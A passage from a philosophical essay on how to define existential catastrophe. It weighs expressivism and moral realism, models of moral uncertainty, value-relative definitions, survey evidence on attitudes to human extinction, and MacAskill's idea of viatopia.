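The same applies to the people making the wish. They can say that they all want the contented world and would still want it after endless reflection, but that it might be a catastrophe, as long as they aren't certain it wouldn't be. Beddor compares this doubt, which no further information could settle, to being torn between becoming a surgeon and a philosopher. Someone might know everything about both careers and remain torn.

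Gamester (2021) answers the charge of smugness without relying on uncertainty, by appealing to indeterminacy where reasonable outlooks disagree about fundamentals. This would keep me from claiming that my side must be right. There might then also be no settled answer to whether the vote for the chosen settlement was an existential catastrophe, even if we knew all the facts and had fixed a loss threshold. That result is tolerable for the settlement but would be hard to accept for a permanent tyranny, although Gamester's condition that both outlooks be reasonable may exclude the tyrant's.

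Beddor's answer is the most useful for Bostrom's purposes, because Bostrom wants us to act on our doubts as well as admit them. But it works only if expressivists can explain what it is to be more or less certain that something is bad. Ridge's solution to Egan's problem depends on the same explanation, and he says he aims to reduce two problems to one.

### How sure we are and how bad it would be

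Bostrom treats doubts about value much like doubts about fact. A cave is unsafe to enter if we can't tell whether a lion lives there, even if the cave is empty. Similarly, suppose an event would reduce biodiversity and have no other significant effect on anyone. If we are unsure whether biodiversity is valuable for its own sake, but sure that losing it would not be good, he thinks we have reason to prefer that the event not happen. An outcome can therefore pose an existential risk even if we know exactly what it will be like and there is in fact nothing wrong with it.

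In the genie case, suppose people are 80 per cent confident that only pleasure matters, in which case the contented world is as good as a future can be. They give the other 20 per cent to the view that knowledge and achievement matter too, in which case that world has only a twentieth of the value humanity could have had. The wish then carries a 20 per cent risk of a flawed realization, even though everyone is certain of all the facts.

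To get this result, we have to keep the degree of confidence separate from the size of the loss. Here are two events that threaten a future worth 1,000. Someone is certain that the first would do limited damage and suspects that the second would ruin everything:

| Event | Confidence that it would be bad | Loss if it is bad | Expected loss | Risk of an existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
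| Limited damage | 100 per cent | 100 | 100 | none |
| Possible ruin | 10 per cent | 1,000 | 100 | 10 per cent |

The expected loss is the same, but only possible ruin is an existential risk.

Michael Smith has argued that expressivists can't draw this distinction. In *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation* (2004), a paper first published in 2002, he observes that judgements about what is desirable look like beliefs in some ways and like desires in others. We hold them with more or less confidence, but they can also move us to act. Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, summarises three ways in which Smith thinks they vary:

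- certitude, or how confident someone is in the judgement;
- importance, or how good or bad she judges the thing to be;
- robustness, or how well her confidence would hold up against new information.

A desire has a strength, and that strength can be more or less stable. Stability might correspond to robustness, but this leaves strength to represent both certitude and importance. The strength of an aversion can't separately represent how sure someone is that an event is bad and how bad she thinks it is.

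Identifying certitude with stability instead does not help. *Metaethical Implications* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) gives the example of someone who swings between strong moral opinions depending on which newspaper she has read. She may be very confident each time, but her confidence is not stable.

Another proposal uses desires about desires. The strength of Mary's desire to keep her promises could represent how important she thinks keeping them is, and the strength of her desire to have that desire could represent how sure she is. Smith objects that the reverse assignment would be equally natural. MacAskill and colleagues add that certainty has a maximum, whereas it is unclear what it would be to desire something completely. They also imagine a demon who will hurt Mary's family unless she wants to keep her promises. The threat gives her a strong reason to want that desire but does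 not make her any surer that promises matter.

Lenman's answer uses an improved version of oneself. Suppose he thinks of his improved self as clever and fully informed, and wants to do what that self would want him to do. His certitude is his confidence about what his improved self would want, and importance is how strongly his improved self would want it. Lenman is quite sure that his improved self would want him to stop smoking, but has no idea whether it would want him to marry.

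Lenman's account describes many everyday doubts well. MacAskill and colleagues object that these are all doubts about a matter of fact, namely what a clever, informed person would want. We can also doubt whether that person's approval is a sign that something is right, and Lenman's account can't explain this doubt. The people making the wish may be certain that the wisest versions of themselves would approve of the contented world and still doubt whether it is right, and Bostrom's warning is about that second doubt.

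Ridge once tried to fill the gap by adding the strength of a person's desire to follow such an adviser, relative to her other desires. In *Expressivism and moral certitude*, Bykvist and Olson (2009) raised several objections to his account. In one of their examples, which Ridge reports, a person falls in love, and her new desires are so strong that her desire to follow the adviser becomes relatively weaker. The account absurdly implies that she is now less confident in all her fundamental moral judgements. In a later paper, Ridge calls their objections powerful and no longer defends the account.

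A more promising answer appeals to two attitudes. On a view that goes back to Allan Gibbard, to judge an act wrong is to have an attitude towards reactions such as blame and resentment. As Beddor explains, Sepielli (2012) lets the severity of the reaction represent importance and the strength of the attitude towards it represent certitude. Someone who is fairly sure that eating meat is slightly wrong strongly favours blaming meat-eaters a little, while someone who suspects that it is very wrong weakly favours blaming them a great deal.

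Expressivists need two attitudes for another reason. "I don't believe that eating meat is wrong" differs from "I believe that eating meat is not wrong", but an expressivist with only disapproval to work with can't easily explain the difference. An expressivist with two attitudes, favouring and blaming, can say that the first speaker doesn't favour blaming people for eating meat, while the second favours not blaming them. Sepielli argues that any version of expressivism that can handle the logic of moral sentences can also answer Smith.

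Bykvist and Olson, in *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude*, also reject this kind of answer. One difficulty, for which Beddor cites them, is that degrees of confidence should obey the laws of probability, and it is unclear what it would mean to favour something to degree 0.8. This is the most damaging point in the debate for a definition of existential catastrophe, because nobody can calculate an expected value from a vague sense of favouring one view more than another.

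Beddor therefore replaces favouring with planning. Plans behave more like beliefs than desires do. It is irrational to plan both to spend the afternoon at the library and to stay at home, although one can want to do both. People also tend to stop reconsidering a question once they have made a plan, as they do once they have formed a belief. And plans seem to come in degrees, since we are fully committed to some and half committed to others.

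Beddor suggests two ways to measure these degrees. The first treats a plan as a belief about what one will do that also guides action, so a degree of planning is a degree of belief. The belief must guide action because a student who learns from an oracle that he will fail an exam does not therefore plan to fail it, and someone who knows that a drug will make her love the tyranny does not therefore plan to love it.

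Beddor's other suggestion is that a plan is a set of dispositions, such as dispositions to do something and to look for ways of doing it. Dispositions come in degrees. A statue, for example, is more fragile if it breaks in a larger share of the cases in which something hits it. Likewise, someone plans to degree 0.8 to blame meat-eaters if the plan's dispositions show themselves in 80 per cent of the relevant cases. Beddor draws on an argument by Simon Goldstein that a rational agent's degrees of planning, measured this way, satisfy the axioms of probability.

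His account is about wrongness, and blame would be the wrong reaction to a catastrophe that is nobody's fault, such as an asteroid impact. Regret might replace blame in the account. People who are 20 per cent confident that the contented world would be a catastrophe would then plan, to degree 0.2, to regret it bitterly.

This is probably the best reply to Smith so far, but each version has a weakness. MacAskill and colleagues doubt that intentions come in degrees, at least when they are decisions to act. The version based on dispositions also seems to misclassify the newspaper reader. If she condemns meat-eating with complete confidence in 80 per cent of cases and defends it with complete confidence in the rest, this version seems to count her as 80 per cent certain that meat-eating is wrong. The version based on belief avoids this problem, but many philosophers do not think that plans are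 beliefs.

*Attitudinal Ambivalence* (2022) reinterprets moral doubt as ambivalence between attitudes and argues that this calls for a fundamentally different response from uncertain belief. That may well fit the experience of being torn over the chosen settlement. But if ambivalence has no probabilities, we can't use it to calculate an expected value, and Bostrom's comparison with the lion in the cave fails.

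Critics remain unconvinced. In *Non-Cognitivism and Fundamental Moral Certitude* (2017), Bykvist and Olson reject two further proposals, and in *Quasi-realism and normative certitude* (2020), written with Stina Björkholm, they still consider the problem difficult. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that accommodating moral uncertainty is surprisingly hard for such views, though perhaps not impossible.

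Expressivists who are already committed to a value function can avoid much of this. They can use Greaves's inequality with probabilities that concern only what will happen, and call a tyrant's takeover of the world an existential catastrophe without any doubt about whether tyranny is bad. They need degrees of moral confidence when they are unsure which value function to use, and in practice nearly everyone who has thought about the far future is unsure.

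### When an expressivist sounds exactly like a realist

If expressivists solve all these problems, they can say a great deal that people usually associate with realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Anti-Realism* lists examples, including "Stealing would remain wrong regardless of what anyone thought of it" and perhaps even "The property of wrongness is instantiated by stealing".

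One reason expressivists can say much of what realists say is minimalism about truth, the view that "It is true that stealing is wrong" means no more than "Stealing is wrong". Anyone willing to say the second can therefore say the first. The same seems to hold for "It is a fact that stealing is wrong", and then for talk of moral properties, beliefs and knowledge. James Dreier named the resulting problem "creeping minimalism" in 2004. Each time a realist tries to say what an expressivist leaves out, the expressivist finds a minimal reading of the words and agrees.

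David Lewis thought Blackburn's programme might well succeed on its own terms. In *Quasi-Realism is Fictionalism*, he imagines a quasi-realist who has earned the right to "echo everything the moral realist says" and does so, even about metaethics. Lewis concluded that such a person is a kind of fictionalist, who talks as if realism were true. Blackburn rejected the comparison in a reply, *Quasi-Realism no Fictionalism*. A fictionalist about existential catastrophe would not really think that a permanent tyranny would be bad, whereas a quasi-realist sincerely opposes it.

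The problem affects the usual definition of moral realism, the view that some claims about value are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. Quasi-realists accept that sentence. If accepting it makes someone a realist, then anyone who says that the contented world would be a catastrophe even if everyone always approved of it has assumed moral realism. But then assuming moral realism would require only opposing the contented world firmly enough and being willing to use the word "true".

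Most philosophers think there is a real difference and have looked for it elsewhere. One proposal is that realists and expressivists disagree about the state of mind a moral claim expresses, which realists take to be a belief and expressivists take to be something more like a desire. Harold (2012) argues that this distinction is in danger of collapsing too, because we have reason to be sceptical of the everyday psychology that sorts states of mind into beliefs and desires. Beddor's suggestion that moral judgements are plans, and that plans are a kind of belief, makes the distinction even harder to draw.

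It seems better to distinguish realists from quasi-realists by what they think moral facts explain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral realism, quasi-realists, unlike realists, deny that moral facts explain anything. A realist may say that people believe tyranny is bad because they have recognised its badness. A quasi-realist will instead cite upbringing, sympathy, evolution and what tyrants do to their subjects. The distinction is imperfect, since some realists, including Parfit, do not think that moral truths cause anything, but it does identify a claim that quasi-realists refuse to make.

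If that is the difference, the standard definitions of existential catastrophe are compatible with either view. Applying Greaves's inequality requires a value function and some probabilities. It does not require an explanation of how people came to accept the value function, let alone the claim that they detected the value of distant futures. Someone who warns that humanity might unanimously choose a terrible future and never find out is committed to a standard that does not depend on what people want. She may believe that moral facts support this standard, but the warning makes sense without them.

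Parfit would insist that the future in question would *really* be terrible. A quasi-realist will be happy to add the word.

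## Writing one definition for people with different values

A realist and a quasi-realist who share a value function will agree about which events are existential catastrophes, but two realists with different value functions may not. Differences in values are therefore a bigger obstacle than differences in metaethics to writing a definition for a whole research field or an international agreement. The writers of such a definition could leave the standard of value unspecified and let each user supply one, or count only events that are catastrophes by every reasonable standard. They could also leave open which futures are good and instead protect humanity's ability to find out.

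### Leaving the standard blank

Greaves's inequality says nothing about where the value function comes from. Her full definition already has two other blanks. An event is an existential catastrophe relative to a time and an evaluator, because the probabilities depend on what evidence that evaluator has at that time. She accepts this relativity without trying to settle who the evaluator is. An open-standard definition adds one more blank:

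*An event is an existential catastrophe by standard V, for an evaluator at a time, if it permanently destroys more than a stated share of the expected value of humanity's future, using V for the values and the evaluator's evidence for the probabilities.*

On this definition, "The vote for the settlement was an existential catastrophe" is incomplete until someone names a standard, such as "by total welfare", just as "Gambling is illegal" is incomplete until someone names a place, such as "in Utah". Realists and anti-realists can use whatever standard they accept. Even error theorists can name one, provided they don't call it correct.

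Forethought's *Better Futures* does roughly this by giving each moral view its own value function, in which extinction is worth 0 and a best feasible future is worth 1. A best feasible future is one that humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well, at about the 99.99th percentile. Which futures qualify depends on the moral view.

But not every set of values fits into the blank. Forethought considers only views that satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility theory. One of these, completeness, requires that for any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good. David Lewis, who thought our values too diverse to measure against one another, would probably have rejected it. Another axiom, continuity, implies that a small enough chance of a terrible outcome can be worth accepting for something better. People who think no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering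 are likely to reject continuity.

For people whose values do fit, the definition does well on most of the tests. Once the standard is fixed, changing people's attitudes cannot change a verdict, and everyone alive could be wrong about whether an event meets the standard. The definition's weakness is that people who use it may only seem to disagree. Suppose Nadia says the vote was an existential catastrophe judged by total welfare, and Tom says it was not one judged by the voters' wishes. Both are right, and each can accept what the other has said. But they would have campaigned on opposite sides, because they disagree about which standard should guide the vote. The definition makes this disagreement clear but does not help them resolve it.

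People can also fill the blank with standards that hardly anyone would want to use. A supporter of a permanent tyranny can truthfully say that its overthrow would be an existential catastrophe by the standard of obedience to the ruler. A government that set aside money to prevent existential catastrophes would have to choose a standard before spending it.

### Counting only what every standard condemns

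One could instead list the admissible value functions and call an event a definite existential catastrophe if it satisfies Greaves's inequality on all of them. It is definitely not one if it satisfies the inequality on none of them, and otherwise its status is indefinite. We treat vague words like "bald" in much the same way, since a man is definitely bald if he counts as bald wherever one might reasonably draw the line.

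The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz uses a similar idea to explain value comparisons. In *Value relations*, he proposes that one thing is better than another if every preference ordering a person could rationally have ranks it higher. The model allows for what Ruth Chang calls parity, in which two things are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. In *Value relations revisited*, Rabinowicz (2012) concedes that the model faces a number of objections, which he thinks he can avoid by reinterpreting what a preference is.

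We can apply the test using the three standards used for the chosen settlement and a threshold of 50 per cent. Suppose a permanent tyranny is worth 1 by total welfare, 2 by the voters' wishes and 1 by the mixed standard. By total welfare, for example, the loss is (500 − 1) / 500, or 99.8 per cent.

| Standard | Expected value beforehand | Extinction | Permanent tyranny | Chosen settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
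| Total welfare | 500 | 100 per cent lost | 99.8 per cent lost | 98 per cent lost |
| Voters' wishes | 50 | 100 per cent lost | 96 per cent lost | 80 per cent gained |
| Mixed | 50 | 100 per cent lost | 98 per cent lost | 60 per cent lost |
| **Verdict** | | definite catastrophe | definite catastrophe | indefinite |

Raising the threshold to 90 per cent changes none of the three verdicts. The settlement's status remains indefinite because it still fails by the standard of total welfare but not by the other two.

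These verdicts match what many people would say about the three cases. But "indefinite" is an odd verdict for anyone with a view of their own. Nadia thinks the vote was a catastrophe and Tom thinks it was a gain, so neither believes the shared definition's verdict.

The test gives a definite verdict more often when moral outlooks agree, and Bostrom argues that many of them oppose existential catastrophes. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who bases ethics partly on commitment to humanity's future as a shared project that includes the search for knowledge and the development of the arts. An existential catastrophe would end that project or leave it little room to grow. It would also frustrate many strong preferences, which matters to people who think a future is good when it satisfies preferences. Others may feel a duty to pass on what they inherited from their ancestors. Many religious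 believers would think that God would be displeased if we destroyed the creation.

There are exceptions, some of which Bostrom mentions himself. A believer might think that an apocalypse sent by God as a just punishment was good on balance. James Lenman has argued that it largely doesn't matter when humanity dies out, as long as it isn't too soon. Bostrom also says that outlooks which agree that existential catastrophes are bad may differ substantially about how bad. This is a problem for the every-standard test, because the loss has to exceed the threshold by every standard, not merely count as a loss.

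In a comment that Forethought quotes, Bostrom says that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. If they do, different standards should also agree more easily. Forethought doubts that futures divide this way. A permanent dictator could create anything from the best possible society to the worst, depending on what he wanted. The more futures there are between these extremes, the more often we should expect the test to be inconclusive.

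### When extinction is not bad

All three standards in the table treat extinction as a total loss. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, observes that many people think extinction would be a catastrophic tragedy but agree less about exactly why. Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too young, so the deaths alone do not seem to explain why extinction would be so terrible.

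Some people deny that extinction would be terrible. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on the weight of suffering* replies to Mogensen's argument against the view that enough suffering can outweigh any amount of happiness. It says that one may reasonably deny that extinction is bad, especially if it came about because people chose not to have children, and that this view of suffering need not imply that extinction would be desirable all things considered. Simon Knutsson discusses the idea that history so far has been worse than an empty world. He thinks it is fine to argue that humans should stop having children and so die out, but insists that nobody should advocate or use violence.

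Now add a fourth standard, on which a flourishing future is worth −100, perhaps because of the suffering it would contain, and extinction is still worth 0. With even odds, the expected value is

0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50

Immediate extinction would raise this from −50 to 0, so it is a gain by this standard. If the standard is admissible, extinction is no longer a definite existential catastrophe.

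Greaves's inequality also stops working. Suppose somebody moves a teacup, with no effect on humanity's prospects. The expected value is −50 before and after, so the event destroys −50 − (−50) = 0. At a threshold of 50 per cent, an event counts as an existential catastrophe if it destroys more than

0.5 × (−50 − 0) = −25

Since 0 is greater than −25, moving the teacup is an existential catastrophe. So is an event that improves the future by raising its expected value from −50 to −30, because it "destroys" −20, which is also greater than −25. The inequality compares the loss from an event with the loss from extinction, but by this standard extinction causes no loss.

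Greaves anticipates this problem, saying that her definitions pick out very bad events only if premature extinction is enormously bad. Otherwise, she says, a definition would probably need a different benchmark. She doesn't propose a general one because she thinks the choice would depend on why extinction isn't bad. Her one example is for people who think it isn't bad because humans harm other animals. They could count only the value of human lives and set the benchmark by how much of that value early extinction would destroy.

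Suppose the −100 consists of 20 for the human lives in a flourishing future and −120 for the harm that humans do to animals. Extinction would then destroy an expected 10 units of human value, and an event would have to destroy more than 5 units of overall value to count. Moving a teacup no longer qualifies, because it destroys no value. A permanent tyranny worth −130 does qualify, because it lowers the expected value by 80. Extinction still increases overall value, so it does not qualify.

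These results are sensible, but the benchmark is now very low. If something made the flourishing future worth −111 instead of −100, the expected value would fall by 5.5, which would also count as an existential catastrophe. The repair also doesn't work for people who think extinction would be good because of the suffering humans themselves experience.

If the fourth standard uses the new benchmark and the other three use the old one, the permanent tyranny is still a definite existential catastrophe, but extinction is not a definite one. Someone who holds the fourth view may accept this, but most people would think a definition of existential catastrophe had failed if it did not clearly include extinction.

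### Deciding which standards are admissible

A single admissible standard can prevent an event from being a definite existential catastrophe. For any event to qualify, the definition must exclude some standards. This is because every value function V has an opposite, −V, that ranks all futures in reverse order. Replacing V with −V reverses Greaves's inequality, so no event can satisfy it on both. If all value functions were admissible, no event would be a definite existential catastrophe.

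Requiring consistency doesn't help, because −V is exactly as consistent as V. Requiring that real people hold the standard doesn't help either, since tyrants have real supporters. Admitting only the standards that people would accept after reflection might still admit those of a perfectly coherent Caligula, and somebody would have to decide how much reflection to require. Rabinowicz's model faces the same issue, because calling a preference "permissible" is already a normative claim.

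Choosing the list is therefore a value judgement, but an easier one than choosing a single standard. Nadia and Tom disagree about whether total welfare or the voters' wishes should decide the settlement case, but they may well agree that both deserve consideration and that obedience to the ruler does not. They can make this judgement, like any other, without assuming moral realism. The ruler's supporters will object that the list leaves out their standard, and telling them it is unreasonable won't persuade them.

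The most honest way to handle this is to publish the list of standards used. A writer can say that an event is a definite existential catastrophe judged by total welfare, the voters' wishes and the mixed standard. This fills the blank in the open-standard definition with several standards instead of one. Bostrom is similarly open about his own choice. To keep things simple, he assumes that lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it makes no difference when a life takes place. He describes this as a simplified version of one important class of theories and says the assumptions could be relaxed.

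### Evidence on how far people agree

If nearly everybody's values overlapped, the list would not have to leave out many of them. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78 per cent said that it would. To find out how bad people think it is, they then adapted a thought experiment of Parfit's. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst:

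- there is no catastrophe;
- a catastrophe immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population;
- a catastrophe immediately kills everyone.

Most participants ranked no catastrophe as best, 80 per cent of people dying as worse, and everyone dying as worst. The researchers asked these participants whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying, or between 80 per cent dying and everyone dying. Parfit thought the second difference was much greater, because everyone dying would also destroy humanity's whole future.

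The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to one of five versions of the question. The first was the plain version above. The second was about zebras instead of humans. In the third, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. The fourth reminded participants to think about the long-term consequences. The fifth, utopian version described a very long future, free of war and crime and "better than today in every conceivable way", which humanity would enjoy unless it went extinct. The researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. They also gave the plain and utopian versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table shows the percentage who thought the step from 80 per cent dying to everyone dying was the greater one, counting only participants who ranked the outcomes as expected.

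| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | | |
| Sterility | 47 | 29 | | |
| Long-term reminder | 50 | 39 | | |
| Utopian future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

All the differences from the plain version were statistically significant except those for sterility among the Americans and for the utopian future among the people focused on existential risk.

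The loss from extinction is the sum of two steps, from no catastrophe to 80 per cent of people dying and from there to everyone dying. Anyone who thinks the first step is greater must therefore think it accounts for more than half of the total loss. Under Greaves's inequality with a threshold of 50 per cent, the death of 80 per cent of humanity is then an existential catastrophe, even if the survivors' descendants rebuild everything. On the plain version, this follows from the answers of 77 per cent of the British participants who gave the expected ranking. Greaves suggests that one might also require the loss to be permanent. That would exclude a catastrophe followed by full recovery, but these participants would still consider it more than half as bad as extinction.

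People can therefore agree that extinction is bad and still have very different value functions. Schubert and colleagues suggest that the answers people gave without a reminder of the long-term consequences may not be their considered views, since a short reminder changed many of them. Participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. But even with the reminder, half of the British participants and most of the Americans did not find it uniquely bad. The utopian version produced the most agreement by telling participants how good the future would be, which is what people with different standards disagree about. Since every version was about extinction or near-extinction, the experiment provides no evidence about how people would judge a permanent tyranny or the chosen settlement.

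More recent surveys show how many ordinary people would object to calling extinction a definite catastrophe. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 579 people, in two American samples and one Chinese sample, about extinction within the next hundred years. Between 66 and 70 per cent of each sample said it would be bad, 21 to 27 per cent said neither good nor bad, and 6.5 to 9 per cent said good. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly for thinking it bad were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of the people who would die. Someone who answers "neither" may not have thought about it much, but if everybody's answer counted, extinction would fail the every-standard test in both countries.

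The best evidence about philosophers' views comes from the 2020 PhilPapers Survey. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 62 per cent of the 1,719 philosophers who answered the question on metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, 26 per cent favoured anti-realism and the rest gave some other answer. A more detailed question had 1,024 answers, and respondents could choose more than one option:

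| Position | Per cent who accept it or lean towards it |
|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | 32 |
| Non-naturalism | 27 |
| Constructivism | 21 |
| Expressivism | 11 |
| Error theory | 5 |

A definition that presupposed moral realism would thus be unacceptable to roughly a quarter of these philosophers. But the majority who believe in moral facts do not seem to agree about what those facts are. In the whole sample, 37 per cent favoured virtue ethics, 32 per cent deontology and 31 per cent consequentialism. On what makes a life go well, 53 per cent favoured a list of objective goods, 19 per cent the satisfaction of desires and 13 per cent pleasure or experience. Philosophers agreed much more about the experience machine, an imaginary device that would give its user any experiences they wanted. 13 per cent would enter it, and 77 per cent would not. Many would probably also object to the contented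 world, where people have constant pleasure but never achieve anything, although someone could refuse to enter the machine without thinking that such a world would be bad.

Bourget and Chalmers (2023) invited 7,685 philosophers to take the survey reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, and 23 per cent completed it. They warn that those who responded may not be typical. Outside six English-speaking countries, they included only philosophers who publish in English. The question on metaethics simply offered the labels "moral realism" and "moral anti-realism", so some respondents may have had in mind the looser kind of realism, which counts some constructivists as realists.

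Bourget and Chalmers also decline to claim that the majority view is a guide to the truth, because it isn't clear that philosophy converges on the truth. The surveys of the public have the same limitation. If everyone on Earth thought extinction was bad, realists could say that people had recognised a moral fact, and expressivists could say that they shared an attitude. The popularity of moral realism also doesn't show that anyone needs it to define existential catastrophe.

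### Protecting the ability to judge and choose

People who disagree about which futures are good may still agree that humanity should be able to keep thinking about the question. Bostrom suggests that our understanding of value might be confused, and that we may not yet be able to imagine the best outcomes. If so, it is valuable to preserve, and ideally improve, our ability to recognise what is good and steer towards it. He offers this as an addition to his definition of existential risk, but one could turn it into a definition. An existential catastrophe would be an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's ability to work out which futures are good and act on the answer.

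William MacAskill develops a similar idea in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), about how society should prepare for artificial intelligence far more capable than any human. Viatopia is a halfway stage from which society is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. Similarly, people lost in the wilderness may not know where they should end up, but they know it would help to climb to higher ground and look around.

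MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism, which aims at a particular ideal society. Many past utopias now look dystopian, and he expects our descendants would think the same of ours. He also contrasts it with solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which he thinks gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive at once.

MacAskill uses Rawls's idea of primary goods, things that rational people want whatever else they want, to describe what viatopia might be like. Societies might have primary goods too, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that would help a society choose well. A wide variety of futures should remain possible, people should be able and motivated to reflect on their values, and better arguments should win out over time. On this approach, an existential catastrophe would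 be an event that put viatopia permanently out of reach.

Extinction clearly qualifies under either wording. A permanent tyranny also qualifies, because hardly anyone outside the ruling circle could act on what they thought was good. The vote for the chosen settlement seems to qualify too. Its people can still debate what is good, but they can no longer act on any conclusion that would require a different population, technology or set of institutions. We can reach this verdict without deciding whether settled life is better or worse than life among the stars.

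However, under the definition based on judging and choosing, it would be an existential catastrophe if humanity found the best possible future and made it permanent, because humanity would lose its ability to choose any other. One could add that the loss counts only if humanity has not already chosen well, but the definition would then need a standard for choosing well.

A viatopia is a society on track for a near-best future, which Forethought defines as one at least 90 per cent as good as a best feasible future. How good a future is depends on one's moral view. For a realist, a viatopia is on track for whatever is in fact best. But if realism is false, and careful reflection would lead different people to want different futures, there may be no single future for a society to be on track for. Suppose two groups would come to want incompatible uses of nearly all the resources in the galaxy,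 and the first group is almost certain to get its way. Their society may be a viatopia for the first group but not for the second. Trade might bring both groups closer to what they want, and MacAskill includes gains from trade among his societal primary goods, but it might not bring both to 90 per cent.

Another objection is that protecting openness takes sides against settled ways of life. In *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, Schliesser (2023) criticizes MacAskill's hope, in an earlier book, that the values guiding the future will be open-minded and morally exploratory. Schliesser objects that preserving a plurality of values is different from accepting deep moral disagreement, which would also mean tolerating "close-minded and morally risk-averse views". He quotes the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who thinks our basic interest is in not being forced to take part in ends we find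 repugnant, rather than in being able to choose our ends.

The people who vote for the settlement could say the same. They have thought about how to live, they don't want to go on exploring, and they may find it repugnant to gamble with their descendants' lives. Openness would also require more of them than keeping an open mind. Bostrom wants humanity to acquire far greater technological capabilities and physical resources, partly because these would expand its options, and the voters have decided to do without them.

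The best reply is that openness is a way of dealing with uncertainty and not a rival ideal. People who love settled life may still wonder whether they are right, and if they are wrong, a permanent halt prevents them from correcting the mistake. Suppose that the voters are 70 per cent confident that settled life is as good as any future could be, and so worth 1 on Forethought's scale. They give the other 30 per cent to total welfare, by which the settlement is worth 0.01. By that standard, carrying on without a halt is worth 0.5, because it offers an even chance of flourishing or extinction. The expected value of voting for a permanent halt now is

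0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.703

If they first worked out which view was right, they would choose the settlement in one case and carry on in the other. The expected value of doing this is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85

Waiting is therefore better unless it adds a risk of extinction above about 17 per cent. If the voters were 95 per cent confident in settled life, they should accept an added risk of only about 2.5 per cent.

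This calculation assumes that the two views fit on a common scale and that thinking longer would reveal the right answer, or at least one the voters would have good reason to prefer. Even if both assumptions hold, it gives a reason to wait only to voters who have doubts. Those who are certain that settled life is best gain nothing by waiting, so an argument from uncertainty does not establish that they have made a mistake.

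Voters who do have doubts may be able to compromise. Forethought suggests that major international laws should include clauses requiring reauthorisation. Under such a clause, the voters could halt development for a century at a time, then vote on whether to renew the halt. They would live as they would under the permanent settlement, but their descendants could change their minds. However, if each vote had a 99 per cent chance of renewing the halt, it would have only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years. Voters who wanted to protect settled life for ever would regard that as a serious loss.
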